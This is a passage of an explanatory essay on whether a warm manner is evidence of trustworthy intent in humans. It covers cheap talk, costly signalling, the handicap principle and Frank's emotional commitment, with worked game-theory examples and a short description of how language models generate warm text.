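# Why human warmth tracks intent, and why a language model's warmth may not: costly signals, hard-to-fake expressions and emotional commitment

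## Why would a warm manner tell you anything about someone's intentions?

People judge one another mainly on warmth and competence, and psychologists connect warmth with intentions. According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick's *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2006), a review of research on how people form impressions, someone who meets a stranger must first judge whether the stranger means good or ill, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Economists, biologists and psychologists have proposed several reasons why a kind manner might be fair evidence of kind intentions in humans. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce large amounts of condolences, encouragement and thanks, and it is unclear how many of those reasons apply to them.

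A stranger sits down next to you on a long train journey, offers you half his lunch, asks about your mother's illness and still remembers her name two hours later. Before you get off, he asks you for a loan, or proposes that the two of you open a restaurant together. You have had hours to observe his manner, but you need to know what he does with other people's money when nobody is checking, which you haven't seen.

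Psychologists define warmth too broadly for this question. Fiske and colleagues count friendliness and helpfulness as warmth, but also sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, and *Stereotype Content* (Fiske, 2018) describes perceived warmth as trustworthiness and friendliness. That may describe well how people's impressions cluster, but if warmth already includes trustworthiness, we can't ask whether it is evidence of trustworthiness. Here, warmth means only behaviour or wording that expresses care, friendliness or sympathy towards someone, whatever the motive. Intent means what an agent is disposed to do to someone when their interests conflict. The conflict matters because a man who shares his lunch when he has too much of it has told you little about what he would do as your business partner if your restaurant were short of cash and he controlled the money.

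Biologists distinguish cues from signals. A cue is a feature that observers can learn from, although informing them is not its function. A signal is an act or trait whose function is to change what an observer believes. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives a predator's height as an example of a cue. Height warns prey, but predators did not grow tall in order to warn them. Smit's definition of a signal, taken from the evolutionary theorist Thom Scott-Phillips, is stricter than the everyday one and concerns behaviour rather than belief. The act must have evolved because of its effect on others, and their response must have evolved to be affected by it. A cue can become a signal. A dog has to bare its teeth to bite, so bared teeth were at first a cue that a bite was coming. Animals that noticed could flee in time, and selection on both sides then turned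 the baring of teeth into a threat display.

The way the stranger on the train talks to the ticket inspector when he thinks you are asleep is a cue, while "I'm so glad we met" is a signal, which he can fake. Smit describes how bluffing spreads among animals. If every animal retreats from a threat display, one that always displays, whatever it means to do next, wins every contest, and its offspring spread. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, once assumed that honest displays last because they spare the group injuries, but a bluffer can exploit a group that trusts every display. So where signals stay reliable, something must be limiting bluffing.

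### How far warmth should move you

Probability theory gives an exact answer to how much a piece of evidence is worth. What counts is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Write T for "the stranger is trustworthy" and W for "his manner is warm". Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid W)}{P(\text{not } T \mid W)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(W \mid T)}{P(W \mid \text{not } T)}$$

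or in words, the odds after seeing the warm manner equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, you think the stranger has a 60% chance of being trustworthy before he speaks, and you know that 80% of trustworthy people have a warm manner, compared with 40% of untrustworthy people. Of 100 such strangers, 60 are trustworthy, and 48 of those are warm; 40 are untrustworthy, and 16 of those are warm. If he is warm, the chance that he is trustworthy is therefore 48 in 64, or 75%. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio is 2, so his warmth doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3. A cold manner would have been stronger evidence, because only 12 of the 36 cold strangers are trustworthy, and your estimate would have dropped to one in three.

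Suppose untrustworthy people learn to seem warm more often. If they are warm with probability 0.6, the ratio falls to 1.33, and a warm manner raises your estimate that the stranger is trustworthy only to 0.67. If they are warm as often as trustworthy people, the ratio is 1 and your estimate stays at 0.6. The intensity of the warmth does not change this. If the stranger shows a tenderness that you would see in one trustworthy person in a thousand, and one untrustworthy person in a thousand shows it too, you have learned nothing about whether he is trustworthy. Warmth is informative only to the extent that the two groups differ in how often they show it, so it is useful to know what keeps untrustworthy people from showing it.

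### What a self-interested partner does

The restaurant shows why they would want to be warm. It is an example from the economist Robert Frank, which Ridley (1996), in *Virtue is a grace*, retells: two friends think of starting a restaurant, one to cook and the other to keep the books, and each could easily cheat the other. Frank modelled joint ventures of this kind as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game that two players play once, each choosing without knowing the other's choice whether to cooperate (keep faith) or defect (cheat). One set of payoffs that fits the story is this, with yours first in each cell:

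| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **You defect** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who cares only about his own number will defect. If his partner cooperates, he gets 6 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If his partner defects, he gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Two such players therefore end up with 2 each when they could have had 4 each. They play only once, so neither can punish the other in a later round, and the table leaves out courts, gossip and anything the players said to each other beforehand. A moving speech about loyalty changes none of the eight numbers. If the speech convinces him that his partner will cooperate, he can expect 6 from defecting, where he might otherwise have got 2.

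That difference of 4 is what a cheat gains from a trusting partner, so he has a reason to be charming. His potential partner has a reason to judge charm accurately. Suppose you would keep faith yourself and could earn 2.7 working alone. If the other person would keep faith with probability 0.6, you can expect 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, from working together, and you should stay out. At 0.75 you can expect 3, and you should go in. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the probability from 0.6 to 0.75 and change your decision. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would leave you working alone, even if the man on the train would in fact have kept faith.

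### When talk is enough

Friendly words on a train come close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that people can send without giving anything up or committing to anything. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the game theory, argue that such talk can be useful but doesn't reliably bring people to a good outcome. Talk doesn't change the payoffs directly, but people act on what they hear, and their actions affect the payoffs.

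Their first example is an employer that does not know whether a job applicant, Sally, has high or low ability. The employer wants able people in a hard job and less able people in an easy one. Sally wants the same, since she would be bored in the easy job if she is able and overwhelmed in the hard one if she is not. So she tells the employer her true ability, and the employer believes her because a lie would land her in the wrong job. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The likelihood ratio of "my ability is high" is therefore very large, although saying it takes no effort.

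They then change the example so that the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor performance. Sally now wants the job whatever her ability, so she says "my ability is high" in the same tone whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio falls to 1, and her claim leaves the employer's prior guess unchanged.

More often, interests overlap only in part. Sally would like to seem somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she ends up in a job she cannot do. Precise claims then stop being informative, because if the employer subtracts a fixed amount from whatever she says, she will add the same amount first. Rough claims can still be informative. If the employer attends only to a few broad categories, Sally may not be tempted to claim the next one up, because that would be too large an exaggeration. The more her interests diverge from the employer's, the fewer and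 broader the categories must be. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved this in 1982. A friend who calls your novel "interesting" may be making a rough claim of this kind.

A statement about the speaker's own plans has to pass a further test. It must be self-committing, in Farrell and Rabin's phrase, meaning that if the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to do as she said. If two colleagues want to have dinner together and do not mind where, "I'm off to Eatery 2" is self-signalling, and it is also self-committing because a colleague who believes it will go there too. In a prisoner's dilemma, "I will work hard, and I expect you to do the same" fails both tests, because the speaker would like her partner to believe it whether or not it is true, and she still does better by slacking once he believes it.

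Ridley also recounts a grimmer version from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his victim, but he fears she will go to the police. She promises not to and may mean it, but they both know that once she is free, she will lose nothing by breaking her promise. Her sincerity doesn't help her, because she would make the same promise if she were lying.

The man who wants to borrow your money is in the same position as the second Sally, because he wants you to say yes whether or not he is trustworthy. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a graduate game theory course at MIT, lists this situation, where the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, among those in which no equilibrium (no stable pattern of speaking and listening) conveys anything. If warm words are all he offers, and he and every other borrower choose them only for their effect,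 the words have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that trustworthy and untrustworthy borrowers are equally likely to use them.

Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as though they would like to cooperate if the other player does too. *A Public Dilemma*, a study of a television show whose contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large sums, found that they cooperated 40% of the time and that a contestant's promise to cooperate was a good predictor of what the contestant did. The audience complicates this finding, because breaking a promise on television may have consequences afterwards, which would give contestants a reason outside the game to keep their word. A contestant's chance of cooperating was unrelated to what the opponent had promised, but that need not mean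 contestants disbelieved the promises, because a selfish player defects in this game either way. Still, the promises carried information when the game's payoffs alone implied they should carry none, so something besides those payoffs must have influenced the contestants.

There are three main proposals for why people who care would be more likely to act warmly than people who don't. The first is that warmth is a costly signal, meaning that warm conduct is a greater burden for someone who doesn't care. The second is that some signs of feeling, such as a smile that involves the muscle around the eye, are hard to produce at will. The third, Frank's theory of emotional commitment, is that feelings such as guilt and sympathy make people keep promises they would otherwise break out of self-interest, and that others can see enough of these feelings to predict how those people will behave.

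All three claims are about what produces warmth in people, and the 0.8 and 0.4 in the worked example depend on claims of that kind. A language model produces warm wording differently. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first adjust those numbers until it predicts well how human writing continues, using an enormous body of text that includes letters of condolence and love letters. They then train it further, on example replies and on scores for its own replies, so that it answers as an assistant would. To answer a message, it computes a probability for every possible next word-piece (a short word or a fragment of a longer one), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is finished.

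## When does the cost of a signal keep it honest?

Warm conduct often takes time, money or effort, and it seems natural to trust someone more once they have given up some of these for you. Economists and biologists have found that whether this trust is reasonable depends mainly on how much more the sacrifice would cost an insincere person than a sincere one. The size of the sacrifice matters much less.

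### Why a degree can tell an employer something

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined an employer who cannot tell two groups of workers apart. A worker in Group I produces 1 unit of value and a worker in Group II produces 2. Anyone can acquire education, which makes nobody more productive in this example. Acquiring y units of it costs a member of Group I y, but a member of Group II only y/2. These costs include time and mental strain as well as money.

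Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y\* units of education belongs to Group II. He pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Stopping halfway to y\* brings no reward, and neither does going past it, so each applicant either gets no education or gets exactly y\*. The employer's belief will prove right if Group I applicants prefer to stay away from college and Group II applicants prefer to go:

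$$1 > 2 - y^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - \frac{y^*}{2} > 1$$

Both hold when y\* lies between 1 and 2. If y\* is 1.5, a Group I applicant who studied would have 0.5 left from his wage of 2, less than the 1 he gets without studying, while a Group II applicant who studied would have 1.25 left. The employer then sees that the educated people he hired produce 2 and the others 1, so he has no reason to change his beliefs. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming.

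If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. So a critical assumption in Spence's model is that the signal costs less for people who have the quality it is meant to show.

Honest signalling can leave every worker worse off. If one worker in five belongs to Group I and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average productivity, 1.8. With signalling and y\* at 1.5, Group I gets 1 and Group II keeps 1.25 after the cost of the signal.

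### An evening of help

Suppose your trust is worth 10 to a new colleague, who could spend an evening helping you move house. If he cares about you, the evening costs him 4, because he gets tired and misses a film but is glad to see you settled. If he doesn't care, it costs him 12, because he is bored and resents the work. He would gain 6 by helping if he cares and lose 2 if he doesn't, so he helps only if he cares. The signal separates the two types of colleague because the benefit is more than the honest sender's cost and less than the dishonest sender's. In this idealised case nobody who doesn't care helps, so the likelihood ratio of an evening's help is infinite.

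Changing the costs shows which part of this matters:

| Cost to him if he cares | Cost to him if he does not | Who helps when trust is worth 10 | What his help tells you |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | Only those who care | He cares |
| 0 | 12 | Only those who care | He cares |
| 9 | 9 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 4 | 7 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 12 | 12 | Nobody | You never find out |

If an evening of helping costs everyone 9, you learn nothing about whether a helper cares, even though 9 is more than twice what the caring helper gives up in the top row. When a caring friend enjoys carrying furniture with you, so that the evening costs him nothing, his help is as informative as if it had cost him 4.

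A signal also has to cost a fraud more than he stands to gain. If your trust is worth 15 to someone, perhaps because he has heard about your savings, he will help you move whether or not he cares, since an evening of helping costs even a fraud only 12. You would then need two evenings of help, which cost a friend 8 and a fraud 24. Anyone who uses warmth as evidence should therefore consider what the other person stands to gain from it, and expect more warmth before trusting him with more.

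Two of Spence's remarks about education also apply to friendship. First, people who acquire a signal need not think of themselves as signalling. Your colleague may simply want to help, and his help is still evidence. Second, a signal may work for one kind of job but fail for another, because its cost can depend on one ability and not on others. Helping with your boxes for an evening costs less for somebody who likes your company, but not obviously less for somebody who keeps honest accounts. A man who enjoys your company but would steal from the restaurant's till has the same cost of 4 as any other friend.

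### The peacock's tail

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how biologists reached the same condition less directly. Biologists were trying to explain the peacock's enormous tail, which looks dangerous to its owner. Darwin had proposed that females prefer males with such ornaments, but he never clearly explained how that preference evolved. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that the tail was attractive because it was dangerous, since a male who has survived with it must be in good condition. He called this the handicap principle, and came to believe that it explained every signalling system, including human language and the messages between cells in one body. He and Avishag Zahavi wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". He also thought that a special kind of selection favoured waste in signals, though according to Penn and Számadó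 he never explained how it worked.

Two years later, in a letter answering his critics, Zahavi suggested instead that males might adjust their displays to their own condition, and that a display of the same size might burden a strong male less than a weak one. In that case an honest display might be only a small burden. Alan Grafen modeled this idea mathematically in 1990. He assumed that the same display burdens low-quality males more, and that each male chooses how much to display according to his quality. In the resulting equilibrium, better males display more and females judge their quality correctly. Grafen concluded that he had vindicated the handicap principle, and the idea, which many biologists had rejected, became the standard explanation of honest signals.

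Males in Grafen's model display despite the risk to their survival because the display brings them enough matings to be worth it. Selection favours the amount of display that does this most efficiently, and nothing in the model rewards waste. Penn and Számadó find the model virtually identical to Spence's, with males in place of applicants and lost survival in place of the cost of studying. Part of the dispute is about what the word "handicap" should mean, since Grafen stated that the costs had to differ between better and worse males. But he also made the substantive claim that honest signalling requires waste, which later mathematics contradicts.

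Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, supplied a general proof. Their framework covers any case in which one animal asks another for something, such as a chick begging its parent for food. Let B(z) be the benefit to the chick of getting an amount z. The parent does best by giving a chick in this condition the amount ẑ, but the chick would like more. What could stop it from exaggerating? The usual method is to add a function T to the chick's benefit, representing whatever else begging does to its chances, so that its total fitness is highest at ẑ. When the two simply add up, they show that any such function has this form near ẑ:

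$$T(z) = D - B'(\hat z)(z-\hat z) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}B''(\hat z) + \varepsilon\right)(z-\hat z)^2 + \dots$$

B′ and B″ are the slope and the curvature of the benefit. Expanding B(z) around ẑ in the same way and adding it to T makes those terms cancel, and what remains is simple:

$$B(z) + T(z) \approx B(\hat z) + D - \varepsilon\,(z-\hat z)^2$$

D is the effect of begging on the fitness of a chick that asks for exactly the right amount, and ε determines how quickly the chick loses fitness as it moves away from that amount. Honest begging is the chick's best choice whenever ε is above zero, whatever the value of D. If D is negative, honest signalling is costly. D can also be zero, or it can be positive, which means begging would benefit the chick even if the parent ignored it. When costs and benefits are multiplied together, as when a display lowers a male's chance of surviving to mate, the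 terms are no longer independent, but honest signals that cost nothing are still possible.

In the second row of the table, for example, the signal costs the friend nothing but would cost the fraud 12. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) likewise attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating. Nobody need ever incur that cost, so a researcher who measures only the costs to honest animals will miss it. The paper cites studies consistent with this, in which peacocks' trains did not hinder their movement and males with longer trains even took off faster.

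The proof establishes which honest arrangements would be stable if animals reached them, but not that animals will reach them. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a game where one individual decides whether to give a resource to another who may or may not need it. When both costly honest signalling and partly honest signalling were possible, the simulated populations were far more likely to end up with the partly honest kind. Human warmth seems more likely to be partly honest than to work like Spence's example, in which the employer is never wrong.

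### Signals a cheat cannot send, and lies he pays for later

Some signals are reliable because a cheat cannot produce them. Biologists call a signal an index if it is physically tied to what it shows, so that its reliability does not come from its cost. (Spence uses "index" differently, for attributes that an applicant cannot change, such as age.) The usual examples are the calls of toads and red deer stags, which reveal body size, apparently because anatomy limits the sounds the animals can make. Some biologists hold that a weak stag cannot roar like a strong one, while Nur and Hasson argued that he could but that it would cost him too much. Penn and Számadó would call such signals only putative indices until someone demonstrates the constraint.

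The man on the train who still remembered your mother's name after two hours must have been listening, so his remembering is close to an index of attention. It doesn't tell you why he listened, and he may have done so because he wanted to ask you for a loan. Facial expressions might be a better index of feeling, if people really can't imitate some of them.

In other cases the signal itself has no cost, but lying can be costly afterwards. Penn and Számadó describe a model by Enquist in which two animals, each either strong or weak, compete for a resource, and each can first send one of two signals that cost nothing. A weak animal that sends the "strong" signal scares off other weak animals and takes the resource without a fight, but it also ends up fighting strong ones. If it loses more in those fights than it gains by bluffing, weak animals do best to signal honestly.

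Among people, reputation can deter false signals as a strong opponent does. If someone would gain 10 from a lie but lose 30 in friends and business if exposed, lying benefits him on average only if his chance of exposure is below one in three. Your cousin's chance is probably higher than that, while a stranger who gets off at the next station may have a lower one. The same kind words are therefore better evidence from the cousin, though they take him no more effort to say. Spence saw signalling costs as a replacement for reputation in markets where people appear too rarely to acquire one. He illustrated the role of reputation with his own introduction, which a reader has more reason to believe if the author expects to publish again and will want readers then.

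A contract makes the later penalty explicit. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* analyses a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by players without reputations. Some players first pay to arrange an agreement, and anyone who accepts it and then defects owes compensation. The players who arrange agreements come to dominate the population if the arrangement costs them no more than roughly what mutual cooperation pays, and if the compensation roughly equals the cost of the arrangement plus the cost of cooperating. If the man on the train signed a written loan agreement that a court would enforce, his manner would matter much less.

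### Time, secrets, apologies and flowers

Most of the costly things people do for one another aren't backed by a contract, so a useful question about each is whether it would cost an insincere person more than a sincere one.

Time spent listening often passes this test. Anyone who listens to you for an hour gives up whatever else they could have done, but the hour is harder to sit through for someone who finds you dull. Putting away a phone and turning down other company adds to the cost, especially for a bored listener, because those things would have relieved the boredom. A salesman's attention fails the test if his commission covers the hour, because listening would cost him about the same if he disliked you.

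Telling someone a secret has a different kind of cost, because the listener could use it against the teller. That risk is greater if the teller plans to do something that would make the listener want to do so. Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who could not trust his victim's promise of silence. She could confess something shameful to him, which he could expose if she went to the police. Her promise would then be believable, because breaking it would hurt her. This works only if the confession is true and he can tell that it is, because she could easily invent a shameful secret.

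Anyone can say "I'm sorry." The psychologists Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe applied the costly-signal account to apologies in 2009 and found that people judged an apology more sincere when the wrongdoer had gone to some expense to make it. This is evidence of how people judge apologies, but their judgments are right only if the wrongdoers who go to that expense tend to be those who value the relationship for its own sake. A man who needs your forgiveness because you are his largest customer may pay just as willingly.

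Gifts are a harder case, because a bunch of flowers costs the same whoever buys it. In the restaurant example, someone working alone earns 2.7. With a trusting partner, an honest person earns 4 and a cheat earns 6, so the partner's trust is worth 1.3 to the honest person and 3.3 to the cheat. The cheat would therefore be even more willing to buy any gift that the honest person would buy, and if they meet only once, the flowers are useless as evidence of honesty.

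Costly gifts become useful if partners can stay together. Suppose everyone must bring a gift costing 5 to each new partnership, and each person has time for ten ventures. A faithful partner stays with one person, earns 40 and buys one gift, which leaves him with 35. A cheat loses his partner after every venture, so he earns 60 but buys ten gifts. He keeps only 10, less than the 27 he could have earned by working alone. Without the gifts he would have kept all 60. The gift should also be worth little to the person who receives it, as cut flowers are. Otherwise the cheat could make up for what he spends with the gifts his new partners bring him.

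### Partners who might leave

Quillien's *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (2020) cites several earlier models with serial cheats, including one in Bolle's *Why to buy your darling flowers*. In Quillien's own model, no one wants to exploit anyone, but cooperation can still collapse.

Two players each choose to Stay in a joint project or to Walk away. A player who Walks gets a fixed amount w. If both Stay, each gets S, his own value for the project. S is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the other player cannot see it. A player who Stays while the other Walks gets nothing. So it makes sense to Stay only if S times the chance that the other player Stays is more than w.

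If w is 0.3 and your partner Stays whenever the project is worth more than 0.3 to him, he Stays 70% of the time, so you need an S above 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to Stay. But he can reason the same way, so he also needs 0.43. He then Stays only 57% of the time, which raises your requirement to 0.53. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 0.63, then 0.81, and then above 1, which is more than any project is worth. So both players always Walk, although in about half of all pairs both would have gained from Staying. Quillien proves that this happens whenever w is above one quarter. Below that, the threshold can settle at a value β for which β = w/(1 − β), and some pairs cooperate.

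Quillien then lets each player send a gift at a cost c before choosing. A player who intends to Walk gets w whatever his partner does, so a gift could only lose him money. The gift costs every player the same, but only one who intends to Stay can benefit from his partner's confidence. Penn and Számadó also accept that differences in benefit, like differences in cost, can keep signals honest.

Exactly two conventions are stable. In one, a gift means "I will Stay if you sent a gift too". Players send one if their S is above

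$$\alpha = \frac{1+w}{2} - \frac{\sqrt{(1-w)^2-4c}}{2}$$

which comes to 0.38 when w is 0.3 and c is 0.05. About 62% of players then send gifts, and about 38% of pairs work together where none did before. In the other convention a gift means "I will Stay whatever you do". The threshold is w + √(w² + c), or 0.67 with the same numbers, so only the keenest third of players make that promise. The conditional convention can survive quite tempting alternatives if gifts are cheap, while the unconditional one can survive expensive gifts if the alternatives are not too tempting.

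Quillien simulated populations of 300 players over 25,000 generations. In some populations, players could send only free signals, and in others they could also send a gift costing 0.05. Free signals helped cooperation when w was low. In a population where everyone always Walked, a few mutants could use the free signal as a secret handshake, Staying only with players who returned it. They benefited from cooperating with each other and lost nothing to the rest. When w was above one quarter, the handshakes still appeared but did not last. Players who sent the free signal and then Walked faced no penalty, so the signal gradually lost its connection with Staying. The costly gift sustained cooperation over a wider range of w. When both kinds of signal were available and w was above one quarter, players very rarely Stayed after receiving only a free one.

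Friendly words on a train are like the free signal, but the loan is a worse problem than any in this model. A partner who Walks gains nothing from your having believed him, so even a small cost deters him, whereas the borrower gains your money. Quillien's equations leave out any benefit to the recipient, so in the model burning banknotes would work as well as giving a gift. Quillien suggests that people choose generosity anyway partly because recipients notice things that benefit them, and because givers have a stake in their partners staying alive and healthy.

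### Paying to join the cooperators

Experimenters have asked people to pay real money for such signals. Much of this work comes from LEVYNA, a laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Its researchers use the public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a pool that all the players share. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns the most by keeping his own money while the others contribute.

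In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 372 Czech university students to a high-cost or a low-cost condition. The students then chose between a "revealed" group, which wasted money, and a "concealed" group, which did not. They report that when the cost was high, cooperators gathered in the revealed group more effectively and put more of their remaining money into the shared pool. But players in the low-cost revealed group earned the most over the five rounds. The waste helped cooperators find each other, but it also used up money they could have invested.

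The laboratory has since published three experiments in *iScience*, with more than 2,200 participants, on whether people choose such signals by intuition or by working out costs and benefits. According to LEVYNA's summary, high-cost signals separated cooperators from selfish people more clearly when participants decided under time pressure. But those signals did not consistently predict who would cooperate afterwards. When participants had longer to think, cooperators were more likely to choose low-cost signals, which more reliably predicted contributions in the later public goods game.

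A more costly gesture is not always better evidence. One possible explanation is that a high cost also deters cooperators once they have time to consider it, which is the failure described by Spence's upper limit on y\*. A signal that separates people may also not predict their conduct, and this matters for warmth too. Someone may feel a real generous impulse and still let you down a week later.

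Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki (2023), in *The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict*, compared people who chose to send a costly signal with people who had to send one. Across four studies with 1,440 participants, costly signals sorted cooperators when people could choose them, but assigning people to signal did not have the same effect. We would expect this from Spence's model, because education in that model sorts workers without making them more productive. If an employee spends time writing kind letters because his manager told him to, a customer who knows this learns little from them about how much the employee cares.

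## How can an emotion commit a person to keeping faith?

A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would free his victim if something held her to her promise not to go to the police. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling looked for a constraint outside her own mind. She could confess a shameful secret or, if she has none, do something shameful while the kidnapper watches, so that he could blackmail her if she broke her promise. Similarly, a company's "right" to be sued helps it borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court.

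The economist Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) and *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can bind people much as contracts do. (A utility function is an economist's description of what someone wants, and how much.) Suppose a kidnap victim would feel guilty for months if she betrayed a kidnapper who had spared her life. That guilt would give her a reason not to talk to the police, even without blackmail. If the kidnapper could see this in her, he could safely let her go. Her conscience would then have saved her life, though it has probably lost her money on other occasions. Frank similarly argues that although a blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where people need to trust one another.

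For this to work, her feeling must last until a detective questions her a week later, and it must then be strong enough to outweigh her wish to see the man in prison. Otherwise he is wrong to release her. He must also be able to tell, before he unties her, that she is someone who will feel this way, because he has no reason to release her if he can't.

Feelings fade, and people plan for it. In *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, Fessler and Quintelier describe an alcoholic who decides to stop drinking after a demotion. He expects his shame to weaken while his craving grows, so he posts the demotion letter on his liquor cabinet. They suggest that people keep photographs of loved ones and religious icons at home for similar reasons. They call a commitment subjective if it rests on feelings and values, and objective if the person has done something that makes backing out costly.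 They imagine one suicide bomber who acts out of outrage and another who has already recorded a video, so that he and his family would face ostracism if he withdrew. The first may falter at the last moment, while the second is more reliable. They argue that signals of objective commitment are also generally more reliable than signals of subjective commitment.

They also object to calling an emotion a commitment device, because that splits a person into one who plans and one who feels. This report uses the term for anything that makes it harder or less attractive to go back on a promise or threat, so guilt qualifies. Their doubt that emotions commit people reliably doesn't depend on the term. The victim's guilt may have faded by the time she meets the detective, but a blackmailer's evidence will still be just as damaging.

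### What guilt does to the payoffs

In the restaurant game, a partner who keeps faith with you earns 4 if you keep faith too, and he earns 6 if he cheats you. Guilt must therefore feel worse to him than losing 2 if it is to stop him. Suppose that cheating a faithful partner feels as bad to him as losing 3, and that he feels no guilt about cheating a cheat. His own payoffs, with his feelings included, are then:

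| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| **He cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **He defects** | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 |

He now prefers to keep faith if you do, though the monetary payoffs have not changed. If you are going to cheat, he still prefers to cheat too. If he thinks you will keep faith with probability x, he expects 4x from cooperating and 3x + 2(1 − x) from cheating, so he will cooperate only if x is above two thirds. Two people with equally strong consciences may therefore cheat each other in self-defence if neither can tell that the other has a conscience.

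The amount of guilt needed to keep someone honest depends on the temptation. If your partner could take 20 by emptying the restaurant's bank account, guilt worth 3 would not stop him. The same man might be reliable about splitting a lunch bill but not about an inheritance.

Anger can make threats believable, as guilt can make promises believable. If someone cheats you out of a small sum, pursuing him may cost you more than you would recover, and a cheat who knows this has little to fear from you. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains Frank's argument that people are less likely to cheat someone who will get angry and attack them even when attacking is not worth it. Schelling had come close to this idea in his essay on bargaining, where he wrote that someone making a threat could pretend to want revenge so badly that he would accept the damage to himself, though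 this would probably be easiest for "the truly revengeful". A threat that succeeds doesn't have to be carried out, so a person known for his temper may seldom have to act on it. Anger could both help and harm the kidnapper's victim. If he can see that she pursues people who wrong her, he is less likely to kidnap her, but if he has already done so, he is less likely to let her go.

### Why some cheats survive

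Frank built a model to show why a conscience might not spread to everyone, even if it helps people find good partners. The model has two types of people: cooperators, who never cheat a partner, and defectors, who always do. They pair up for ventures like the restaurant, and whichever type earns more becomes more common.

*The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Living Economics' summary of Frank's argument, describes a case in which defectors are born with a letter D on their foreheads. Cooperators would then work only with each other and earn 4, while defectors would have to work with each other, earn 2 and die out. If nobody could tell the types apart, people would pair up at random. A defector would then always earn 2 more than a cooperator with the same partner (6 against 4 with a cooperator, 2 against 0 with a defector), and cooperators would die out.

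The interesting case is in between, where people can recognise a defector but only with some effort, such as asking around or having a long lunch. Suppose that inspecting partners costs a cooperator 1 and always gives the right answer. A cooperator who inspects finds another cooperator, earns 4 and keeps 3 after paying for the inspection. One who trusts whoever comes along earns 4h on average, where h is the proportion of cooperators in the population. Inspecting is worthwhile when

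$$4 - 1 > 4h, \quad \text{or} \quad h < 0.75$$

and this determines what everyone earns:

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperator who trusts anyone | Cooperator who inspects | What cooperators do | What defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 | Inspect | 2 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3 | Inspect | 2 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3 | Trust | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | Trust | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they inspect, earn more than defectors and become more common. Above 75%, there are so few defectors that nobody looks for them, so defectors do very well and become more common. The population settles at about three cooperators to every defector. It would settle there even if people could earn 2.7 by working alone, as in the earlier version of the restaurant, because a cooperator who inspects still earns more than that.

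If inspection costs k instead of 1, the share of cooperators balances at 1 − k/4, which is 90% when k is 0.4 and 60% when k is 1.6. If k is above 2, a cooperator who inspects ends up with less than a defector, and cooperation collapses.

### Cheats who look honest

That model assumes that inspection is always accurate, which is a strong assumption if the inspection is a lunch. A mimic is an agent that shows the signs of a cooperative disposition without having it. If defectors can become perfect mimics, inspection reveals nothing and lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, so nobody inspects. Everyone pairs up at random again, defectors get 2 more than cooperators whatever the mix of the two, and the cooperators disappear.

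But imperfect detection can be enough. Having a cooperating partner rather than a defecting one raises your payoff by 4, whichever type you are. Defecting raises it by 2, whoever your partner is. So cooperators do better than defectors if their chance of getting a cooperating partner is more than 50 percentage points higher.

Suppose that 95% of cooperators, but only 5% of defectors, have a certain open manner that everyone can recognise without effort. People who have it pair up with each other, and the rest pair up among themselves. In a population split evenly between the types, about 90% of cooperators end up with a cooperating partner, compared with about 10% of defectors. Cooperators then earn 3.6 on average and defectors 2.4. As cooperators become more common, they make up more of the people without the manner, and the defectors in that group can exploit them. The population therefore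 settles at about 94% cooperators.

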